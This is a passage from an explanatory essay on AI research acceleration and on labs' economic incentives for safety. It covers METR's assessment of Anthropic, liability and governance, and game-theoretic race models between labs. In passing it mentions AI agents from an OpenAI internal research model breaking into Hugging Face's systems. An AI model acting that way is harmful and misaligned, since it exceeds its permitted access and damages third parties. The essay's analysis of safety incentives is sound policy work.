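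Acceleration could be narrow, bringing better hacking agents well before new cures, and it would then be easy to misread. Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with checkable answers, so an index built from them could show rapid acceleration that few people outside software notice. But narrow gains can spread, since an agent trying to improve a benchmark score might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any task.

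### Money as another loop

The calibration holds a lab's compute fixed. In practice, a better model earns more money, which the lab spends on chips, data and staff to improve the next model. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both this economic feedback and technological feedback. In the model, research in one sector also makes research in others more productive, and growth becomes explosive (faster than exponential) if the combined feedback outweighs the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

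In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, the simulated economy reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result suggests that growth would keep accelerating until it hit some limit the model leaves out.

This result is much more dramatic than the 0.6, but the two papers address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's models, which people still supervise closely, are enough to cross the threshold. Davidson and colleagues start from complete automation of software research, which no lab has reached. Including the economic loop brings the two results closer together. Cunningham and colleagues adopt the same framework in an extended version of their model, where the strengths of the loops add up. A research loop of 0.6 would then need only another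 0.4 from the economic loop to cross the threshold. Nobody has estimated the economic loop's strength, and turning money into data centres takes time.

Within individual companies, better AI already brings in money that funds further AI research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading labs' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of this acceleration reflects the rising share of Anthropic, the fastest-growing lab, in the total. Labs still pay for most of their spending with investors' money, and investors act on their expectations, so a lab can profit from this feedback loop as soon as investors believe in it.

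### What the labs' own data show

METR instead looked at how fast one lab's models were improving. Between mid-August and late October 2026, its staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version.

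The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall range is wider, and it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

Estimates of the speed-up depend heavily on which models they include. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and otherwise the old trend. Unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. When METR included models from every developer rather than only Anthropic's, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models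 About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Since compute contributes part of the total and has not sped up, everything else, chiefly algorithms and data, must be improving at more than twice its old rate. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses that this number is uncertain. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the guess implies that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 without AI's help.

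In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model gave a far higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. Over the same 16 index points, a twelvefold gain would be 17% a point, above the economists' 15% threshold. But that model is presumably more capable than Opus 4.8, and if the gain is spread over 18 or more points, it falls below 15% a point. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

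METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but isn't confident that there won't be one. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote in a statement that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

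In its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) three weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had instead found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). DeepMind surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists and tracked an internal index of 92 tests. The share of code changes that agents completed by themselves rose only from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment.

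When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute spent on running models to write code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI did not say what it had grown to, which could be anything from a small fraction to most of the total.

| Lab | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
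| Anthropic, assessed by METR | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, unreleased models included | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Google DeepMind | Growth in an index of 92 tests since April 2026 | 1.3 times the earlier rate, not statistically significant |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute spent on internal coding by AI | 100-fold rise in six months |

The OpenAI figure is compatible with the other two because it measures how much AI labour the lab buys, not what that labour achieves. It does suggest that OpenAI thinks the labour is worth buying. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab spends its budget well, with the most going to whatever helps most, the share spent on AI labour indicates how much the research depends on it. They cite rough figures for how far a better model can stand in for more copies of a model, which imply that AI labour would have to take up at least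 half of the research budget before the loop could sustain itself. Those figures date from 2023, and OpenAI has not published the share it spends on AI labour.

METR's and DeepMind's results are closer than their headlines suggest. DeepMind's index rose about 30% faster after 1 April, at 0.118 points a month compared with 0.091 before. With only about six months of data, DeepMind could not distinguish that difference from chance, but this doesn't rule out an acceleration. A 30% speed-up is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The labs used different tests and starting dates, and Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research, which is consistent with the figure of 1.4 for all developers.

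DeepMind's report is harder to reconcile with what Google's leaders have said. In the week of its release, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors, which is compatible with no measurable acceleration. But in a 30 November interview, summarised in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement with the lab's faster progress. The effect of AI on the lab's research may have changed in the six weeks between the report and the interview. Until DeepMind publishes newer measurements, its October data are better evidence than an executive's explanation of the lab's progress.

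Anthropic's doubled pace is also compatible with a loop too weak to sustain its own acceleration. With a loop strength of 0.6, each improvement from outside inputs such as new staff or chips leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. As long as the lab kept adding staff and chips at its usual rate, its progress would settle at 2.5 times the pace those inputs could produce alone. That would already make a large difference to a parliament writing a law or a programmer changing careers.

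## What would a lab take into account if it had no rivals?

A lab's care matters more as its research speeds up. People often blame competition when labs are careless. We can see how much of the problem competition causes by considering a world with only one AI lab. Nobody could overtake this lab, so it would lose some revenue but no customers during a two-month safety review. It would still have several reasons to prevent harm to other people, but most of them would be too weak.

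### Reasons for a lone lab to be careful

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe the reasons any company has to make its products safe. The most familiar is that customers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous. Dario Amodei has similarly claimed that businesses want AI models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). A lab with no rivals would not lose such customers to a safer competitor, but the customers could use AI less or not at all.

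Customers can only reward safety they can judge. Few airline passengers could inspect the software that flies the plane, and even experts find neural networks hard to explain. Customers also have little reason to pay to protect strangers. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the people at risk included pedestrians, who had not bought the cars.

A lone lab has more reason to protect its reputation than one lab among many. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses how an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. A lab at fault would share that damage with any other labs in the industry, so a lone lab would bear all of it. But a lab's reputation suffers only from what people find out, and Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken into its systems.

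Lawsuits can protect strangers as well as customers if the victims can identify the lab and prove what it did. Anthropic acknowledged in its October 2026 filing to go public that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Finally, the people who run a lab may care about others. Askell and colleagues analyse companies as if they wanted only profit, but call this assumption a worst case and consider it implausible. Staff and founders would also be harmed by a catastrophe, but fear for their own lives does little to deter them from taking small risks that affect everyone, and concern for other people could deter them more.

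### When business customers pay for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how far customer demand would push a lab to invest in safety. In the main model, a single lab with no rivals sells access to its AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. The lab pays nothing, but it can charge more for a safer AI because the AI is worth more to the agencies.

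Events in the model happen in this order:

1. The lab chooses how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each business over the price of access.
3. Each business chooses how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The businesses compete for consumers.

The lab's training helps every business at once, so the lab has more reason to invest when it has more customers. But it has already paid for the training by the time it negotiates the price, and each business keeps part of the gain. As long as the businesses also do some training of their own,

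lab's investment ÷ best investment = (lab's share of the gain)^(1/(1 − ρ))

The best investment is the amount that would maximise the combined profits of the lab and the businesses. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the lab's training carries over to the businesses' tasks. If the lab captures half of the gain and ρ is 0.5, the lab invests a quarter of the best amount. It invests even less if it charges for usage instead of charging a flat subscription, because usage fees discourage the businesses from using the model and leave a smaller gain to share.

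The businesses tend to make the opposite mistake and invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. For example, a travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and also takes sales from other agencies, which is good for that agency but not for agencies as a group. If the lab does so much training that the businesses add none, the lab can invest too much or too little, depending on its bargaining power and how fiercely the businesses compete.

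Tsoy also compares these amounts with a measure of welfare that adds profits to what consumers gain from the products. Where the businesses do some of the training, the lab falls short of the best amount by this standard too. This measure leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. Counting that harm usually strengthens the case for safety training, but not always, because training makes the product cheaper to supply, so people use it more, and some accidents happen however much the model is trained.

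The model covers errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice but excludes catastrophes. It also leaves out bystanders, who matter most when a lab automates its research. A business customer such as a travel agency would not have paid OpenAI extra to isolate the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

### Companies with a public mission

A lab's directors might want to protect outsiders even when no customer pays for it, but if the lab is an ordinary American company, their duty to shareholders can stop them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Twitter as an example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner.

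Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which loosens this constraint. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that directors of such a company in Delaware can weigh shareholders' returns together with its stated mission and the interests of people it materially affects. The law lets the directors decide how much weight to give each. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing, so a hospital whose records an AI agent corrupted could not sue on that basis.

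Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Boston 25 News, the trust elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes for those seats. The trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The trust therefore has a great deal of influence but may be unable to replace a majority of the board if the founders object. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive for profit, though they may still want more to donate.

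*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School are sceptical of such guardians. In November 2023, the nonprofit directors who controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, so the board reinstated him, and the directors most concerned about safety left. If OpenAI had been the only lab, its employees would have had nowhere comparable to go, and the board might have won.

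Fried thinks Anthropic's arrangement is more workable because, at least under the terms he discussed in June 2026, a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust. Trustees who know this will avoid going too far. That may help the trust survive, but it also limits how much profit the trustees can sacrifice for outsiders.

### Why a lab can ignore most of a catastrophe

A profit-seeking lab would take too few precautions against the largest accidents even if every victim could win in court, because a company cannot lose more than it has. This is called the judgment-proof problem. The earlier example had a lab worth $500 billion and an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. Suppose the chance of the accident starts at 1% and the lab can halve it repeatedly, for $1 billion each time. All these figures are invented.

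| Halving | Chance of accident afterwards | Expected saving for everyone, $ billion | Expected saving for the lab, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 2nd | 0.25% | 25 | 1.25 |
| 3rd | 0.125% | 12.5 | 0.63 |
| 6th | 0.016% | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 7th | 0.008% | 0.8 | 0.04 |

The lab pays to halve the expected harm twice and then stops, because a third halving would cost it $1 billion and save it only $0.63 billion. Six halvings would be best for society. The four that the lab doesn't pay for would cost $4 billion and reduce the expected harm from $25 billion to $1.6 billion.

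The limit also distorts which accidents the lab tries to prevent. A $10 trillion accident does 100 times as much harm as a $100 billion one, but it costs the lab's owners only five times as much. They therefore have too little reason to shift money from preventing frequent mishaps to preventing rare disasters. If an accident killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages.

Real labs have become valuable enough to reduce the problem, but not to remove it. Investors expected Anthropic's listing to value it at $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. At that value, the lab deciding whether to skip a two-month review would expect to lose $1.5 billion by skipping it, instead of $0.5 billion. It would still skip the review, because it would gain $2 billion.

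Most of that $1.5 trillion is a bet on future profits, not money that Anthropic could pay to victims. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and made a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. This matters more for compensation than for deterrence, because the owners would lose their shares' value whether or not the victims got it. Insurance would not make up the difference at present. Anthropic's filing warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises big insurance question* reports. (Lawmakers have ways to make judgment-proof companies more careful, such as compulsory insurance.)

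Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, adds that a lab may expect the government to rescue it. If officials considered a lab with no rivals too important to fail, its owners might not lose even the $1.5 trillion.

### Short horizons and shared research

Owners bear the loss from an accident, but managers decide whether to risk one. Suppose a manager skips ten reviews, each of which adds a 0.1% chance of disaster. There is a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong, in which case the manager will look efficient, because the board sees the earlier launches but not the risk. If the manager's bonus depends on this year's results, even the risk of ruining the owners may hardly affect the decision. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident, according to Trout, so they may not see the risk either.

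Anthropic's founders have protected themselves against some of this pressure. They hold 50.1% of the votes, which lets them make decisions that other shareholders dislike, and the company has warned investors that its decisions may conflict even with its long-term financial interests, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. This should help the company give more weight to the long term, but it also means that other shareholders could do little if the founders were overconfident.

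Safety research has a different problem, because much of its benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. Part of this problem would disappear if there were only one lab, because no other lab could copy its work. But universities and makers of small models still could, and the general public would be safer without paying the lab anything. This would reduce the lab's spending on safety even though it had no rivals.

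### How much safety would society pay for?

Charles Jones, the Stanford economist, has estimated how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US government agencies value preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. His main calculation assumes that:

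- AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction, ten years from now;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

Jones concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best amount falls to 8.3%. If future people get modest weight, it rises to 29.5%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he gave a minimum of 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

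The percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, but reducing the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to count the spending as if it lasted one year instead of ten. With all ten years counted, the main assumptions would justify no spending, because under them spending reduces risk so little.

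A smaller programme could still be worthwhile if safety work is more effective than Jones assumes. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 a person, which would be justified if it cut a 1% risk by at least a twelfth. In Growiec and Prettner's model (*The Economics of p(doom)*, 2025), society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid a risk of even about 1%. But that figure assumes the risk is eliminated entirely, and nobody knows how to do that.

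The value of a small reduction in risk is a better benchmark for a lab, because it doesn't depend on how effective spending is. At $10 million per life, removing a 0.01% chance of extinction is worth $1,000 to each American, or $340 billion in total. It is worth $150 million to the owners of a $1.5 trillion lab, plus whatever they would pay to protect their own lives. A lab that considered only its owners' wealth would reject a $200 million safety project that achieved this reduction, even though the benefit to the country would be more than a thousand times the cost.

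Labs would not close the gap just by caring more about the social costs. Jones's minimum of $310 billion a year is nearly ten times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first half of 2026, so no lab could pay for such a programme alone.

### What a lab that cared about welfare would do

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, an IMF working paper, ask how a lab that cares about more than profit should price its AI. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) Their lab has a monopoly on an AI that can replace some workers. A monopolist that wants only profit follows Lerner's rule:

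(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ ε

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. For a lab with wider aims, the 1 on the right becomes a number M that reflects those aims. Suppose a unit costs $1 to supply and ε is 2.

| What the lab wants | M (invented) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1 | $2.00 |
| Profit and general welfare | 0.5 | $1.33 |
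| Profit and a stable labour market | 1.2 | $2.50 |

A lab that values general welfare charges less than the monopoly price, because that price excludes people willing to pay more than it costs to serve them. A lab charges more at first if it wants to spare workers a sudden loss of income, because a higher price slows businesses' adoption of the AI. It then lowers the price as workers adjust.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 occupations, assuming that AI can do each job at half the cost. In every occupation, the gains from cheaper AI outweigh concerns about inequality, so a lab that values both profit and welfare should price closer to cost. They point out that a monopolist's high price already slows the replacement of workers, at customers' expense. If a lone lab raised its price further, it would harm customers a lot and protect workers only slightly more.

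This advice applies to AI that carries no existential risk, and it concerns how labs sell models, not how fast they develop them. A lab could follow it by selling its current models cheaply and still take longer to develop the next one.

Low prices are not good evidence that a lab cares about welfare, though, because it may sell cheaply now to attract customers whom it plans to charge more later. High prices don't prove the opposite either, because when capacity is short, a price close to running costs mainly produces a queue. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic says demand for computing power has historically exceeded what it had available.

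The share of compute that a lab devotes to safety seems more promising. Gan models a lab that gives safety 5%. For comparison, Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured by then, and a call by Bengio and colleagues (2024) for at least a third of research budgets to go to safety. But a selfish lab would also spend heavily on safety if it thought the danger was great enough. In one of Gan's scenarios, moving compute from customers to safety early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, and customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received over 18 months. For a lab worth $1.5 trillion, those 11 percentage points are worth $165 billion, while 11.5% of 18 months' revenue is about $6 billion at Anthropic's pace in the first half of 2026.

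The best evidence that a lab cares about more than profit would be a decision that costs it money even in the long run and protects people who could not have paid it, sued it or found out what it had done. For example, a lab might delay a profitable model over a 0.1% risk, or promptly tell strangers about a break-in they had not noticed. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press (via Boston 25 News) that the real test is when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic has warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but a company would want that warning on record even if it never intended to give anything up.

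## What does competition do to a lab's incentives?

A lab with no rivals would already take too few precautions, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Competition weakens the incentive further. A cautious lab can lose the race as well as some revenue, and its caution no longer keeps it safe, because a rival may cause the accident instead.

### A game between two labs

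Two hypothetical labs can each race, by automating their research as fast as they can and cutting safety work, or hold back. The figures are invented and in billions of dollars.

- The first lab to build a far more capable model wins a prize of 100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.
- A catastrophe costs each lab 600, whichever of them causes it, and nobody collects the prize.
- The risk of catastrophe is 10% if one lab races and 15% if both do.

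If both labs hold, each gets 0. A lab that races alone expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 from the prize and 0.1 × 600 = 60 in losses, a net gain of 30. Its rival expects the same loss of 60 and no prize. If both race, each expects 0.85 × 50 = 42.5 from the prize and 0.15 × 600 = 90 in losses, a net loss of 47.5.

| Expected payoffs (A, then B) | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 | −60, +30 |
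| A races | +30, −60 | −47.5, −47.5 |

If B holds, A gets 30 by racing and nothing by holding. If B races, A loses 47.5 by racing and 60 by holding. Racing is therefore A's best choice either way, and B faces the same payoffs. So both race, and each ends up 47.5 worse off than if both had held. This outcome, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, doesn't require either lab to make a mistake or be unusually greedy.

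A company that owned both labs would not race. Racing with one of them would bring in an expected 90 but cost 120, because the company would bear both labs' losses. In this game, each lab ignores its rival's losses, as it does those of other outsiders. The table leaves out harm to everyone else. If the catastrophe also did $10 trillion of harm to the rest of the world, two racing labs would impose an expected external cost of $1.5 trillion while competing for $100 billion.

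The dilemma depends on how much risk the second lab adds. If joining the race raised the risk from 10% to more than about 17%, a lab whose rival was already racing would do better to hold. If joining added no risk, the lab would gain 45 by racing, whether it stood to lose 600 or 600,000 in a catastrophe. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same effect in a model of when rivals deploy a dangerous AI. Every player suffers the catastrophe whoever wins, so its size doesn't affect their decisions. "Someone else would do it anyway" is therefore a good excuse only for a lab that adds little to the danger, and each lab has an interest in believing that it adds little.

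### Speed, safety and the number of labs

Real labs choose how hard to race as well as whether to race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. In the model, if more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

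A much simpler race than theirs, with the prize and losses from the two-lab game, illustrates why. Several equal labs compete, and one is sure to win. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed. The winner's risk of catastrophe is proportional to the share of its own resources it spent on speed, reaching 20% if it spent nothing on safety.

A lab that spends 1% more on speed raises its chance of winning by about *k*%, where *k* is the fraction of the labs that are its rivals (a half with two labs, two thirds with three). It also raises the risk it will run if it wins by 1%, and a catastrophe would then cost it 700, the lost prize plus the 600. The lab stops speeding up when the gain equals the cost:

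*k* × (1 − risk) × 100 = risk × 700, so risk = *k* ÷ (7 + *k*)

| Number of labs | Share of resources spent on speed | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff for each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| 3 | 43% | 8.7% | −21.7 |
| 5 | 51% | 10.3% | −43.6 |
| 10 | 57% | 11.4% | −59.5 |

With two labs, each still expects to gain from the race. With three or more, every lab would prefer that nobody built the technology, but none drops out. A lab that left the three-way race would still face the 8.7% risk created by the other two, an expected loss of 52, and would give up its chance of the prize.

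Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a cutoff of this kind, which they call a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI in markets below that size, but in larger markets they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's policy school that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). The table's cutoff between two and three labs comes from invented figures, and nobody knows where the cutoff lies for the real industry.

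Competitive pressure to sacrifice safety would explain why some lab leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic while spending billions to build it. It also gives them a selfish reason to want regulation, as Bueno de Mesquita points out, because a rule that binds every lab relieves that pressure. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI publicly called for a slowdown in September 2026, which fits this prediction. Sincere concern for the public would also explain their calls, so they are weak evidence about motives.

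*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models AI teams that skimp on safety to finish first. In the model, extra teams and greater enmity between teams can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can information about rivals' progress, because a team that knows how far ahead its rivals are has more reason to cut exactly the corners needed to beat them.

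### Policies that change the race

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer, because developers can put them into safety as well as speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore reduce the risk in an industry of ten labs and increase it in an industry of two. Even where extra resources make AGI safer, its earlier arrival leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

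Consolidation reduces the pressure on labs to hurry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. However, a small group of protected labs could charge more and would hold more power.

A lab can also gain by committing to spend less on speed. In the two-lab race from the table, suppose one lab binds itself to spend only 10% of its resources on speed, for a risk of 2%. Its rival can now stay ahead with less effort, so the rival's best reply is to cut its own spending on speed from 33% to 20%. The cautious lab wins only a third of the time, but the overall risk halves to 3.3%, and the cautious lab's expected payoff rises from 6.7 to 12.7.

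The rival does even better, at 44, so each lab would rather the other one made the commitment. The commitment also has to be binding, because once the rival has slowed down, the cautious lab would do best to speed up again, to about 27%. A rival that foresees this will ignore a commitment the lab can quietly drop.

A government could also enter the race with a cautious project of its own, which, according to UChicago Harris, could offer a safer path to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. The economists claim only that these policies improve welfare in some environments. If politicians later told the public project to hurry, it would add another competitor to the race.

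### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a new AI immediately or test it first and decide later. Neither firm knows at first whether its AI is safe. Releasing the AI reveals this, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after paying for part of the harm. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters, for instance because its users' data improve the product and customers find it costly to switch.

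In an example with invented numbers, two firms have products so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and there is a 55% chance that they are unsafe. A safe product earns 100 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs 100 in liability. A test would show with certainty whether the products are safe. A firm that releases immediately loses 10 on average in the first period (45 − 55), and the firms learn nothing from the release that the test would not show. Together they do best by waiting for the test, but whether they wait depends on how much a head start is worth.

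| First mover's later market share | Rival waits: payoff from releasing / waiting | Rival releases: payoff from releasing / waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26 / 22.5 | 17.5 / 9 | Both release early |
| 70% | 21.5 / 22.5 | 17.5 / 13.5 | Each does what it expects of the other |
| 60% | 17 / 22.5 | 17.5 / 18 | Both wait |

At 80%, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma again. At 70%, both would be content to wait, but either will release early if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues attribute this to fear of missing out, and find that it greatly widens the range of conditions in which firms release too soon. A rush is also more likely when the firms use similar technology, because if one firm's AI proves safe, the other's probably will too. The firms can therefore expect to compete later, which makes a head start worth more.

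The opposite problem arises when tests are unreliable. Suppose now that a product has a 62% chance of being unsafe, a test catches only 70% of unsafe products, and a first mover keeps 60% of the market. If both firms released at once, each would expect to earn 7. But a firm that releases alone expects to lose 1.2, while its rival watches what happens and expects to earn 15.2. So each waits for the other to go first, and both end up with 3.2.

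This delay lowers the firms' joint profits but may benefit everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that society does best when neither firm releases early, provided that a catastrophe would do enough harm and the future counts about as much as the present. But the model assumes that the harm stops once a firm withdraws its product, so it leaves out accidents that would leave a rival lab unable to learn from them.

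Their remedy has two parts. The law should first set a firm's liability at

total harm ÷ (1 + consumers' gain per dollar of profit)

The liability is less than the total harm because a firm that hesitates also withholds benefits it is not paid for. If consumers gain a dollar for each dollar of profit, the firm should pay for half the harm. For a $10 trillion accident, that is still $5 trillion, far more than any lab could pay. The second part is to make being first less valuable and AI systems less alike. Choi and colleagues suggest supporting models that anyone can download and giving academic researchers more computing power. Where that isn't enough, they think governments may need to regulate releases directly, as the EU's AI Act does.

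Their advice on open models conflicts with the case for consolidation. Free models make being first less profitable, but they also let more developers join the race. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the newcomers can get close to the leading labs, since a university group that adapts last year's model puts little pressure on OpenAI.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The results of these models depend on the gap between winning and losing. In the two-lab race with adjustable safety, the winner took the whole prize of 100. If the winner got 60 and the runner-up 40, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 6.7% to 1.5%, because each lab would be racing for the difference of 20. Several labs sell comparable AI models today, so the market looks more like a shared one than a contest with one winner.

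Labs act on what they expect to gain from winning. Trout suggests treating their leaders as basically rational people who believe that whoever wins the race to AGI will decide humanity's fate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such hopes may be exaggerated and disputes the view that racing is in a competitor's own interest. If that argument is correct, changing what lab leaders believe would slow the race without any new rule.

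The risk also depends on how reliably the faster lab wins. In the version above, a little more speed slightly raises a lab's chance of winning. If the faster lab always won, however small its margin, each would keep edging ahead of the other until both spent everything on speed, and the risk would reach 20%. The online essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* traces the bleak result of a very simple two-player race to unrealistic assumptions and relaxes some of them. AI research is unpredictable enough that the first version is more plausible, at least while no lab is far ahead.

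The two-lab game treats the rival's choice as fixed, but *Against racing to AGI* stresses that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose a lab thinks its rival has a 20% chance of racing if the lab holds and an 80% chance if the lab races. Holding then has an expected payoff of −12 and racing −32, so a purely selfish lab should hold. But the lab's choice can influence its rival only if the rival can see what the lab is doing and still has time to respond. Labs can see each other's product launches, but they can't easily see how many agents a rival has put to work on its next model.

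The assumption that safety work slows labs down is weakest for everyday accidents. Customers want reliable products, and Trout notes that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should make labs work harder to prevent many kinds of accident. But he also argues that labs are neglecting research into rare catastrophes. The race models are about catastrophes, so the trade-off between safety and speed is a reasonable approximation in those models.

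Nobody knows the probabilities, either. If one lab in the two-lab game thought the risks were a tenth of their true size, it would expect to gain 40 even with both labs racing. It would see no dilemma and would turn down an offer to hold back together. Its better-informed rival would then expect to lose 60 by holding back and 47.5 by racing, so it would race too. When labs disagree about the risks, the most optimistic one can lead the others to race.

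### When a lead compounds

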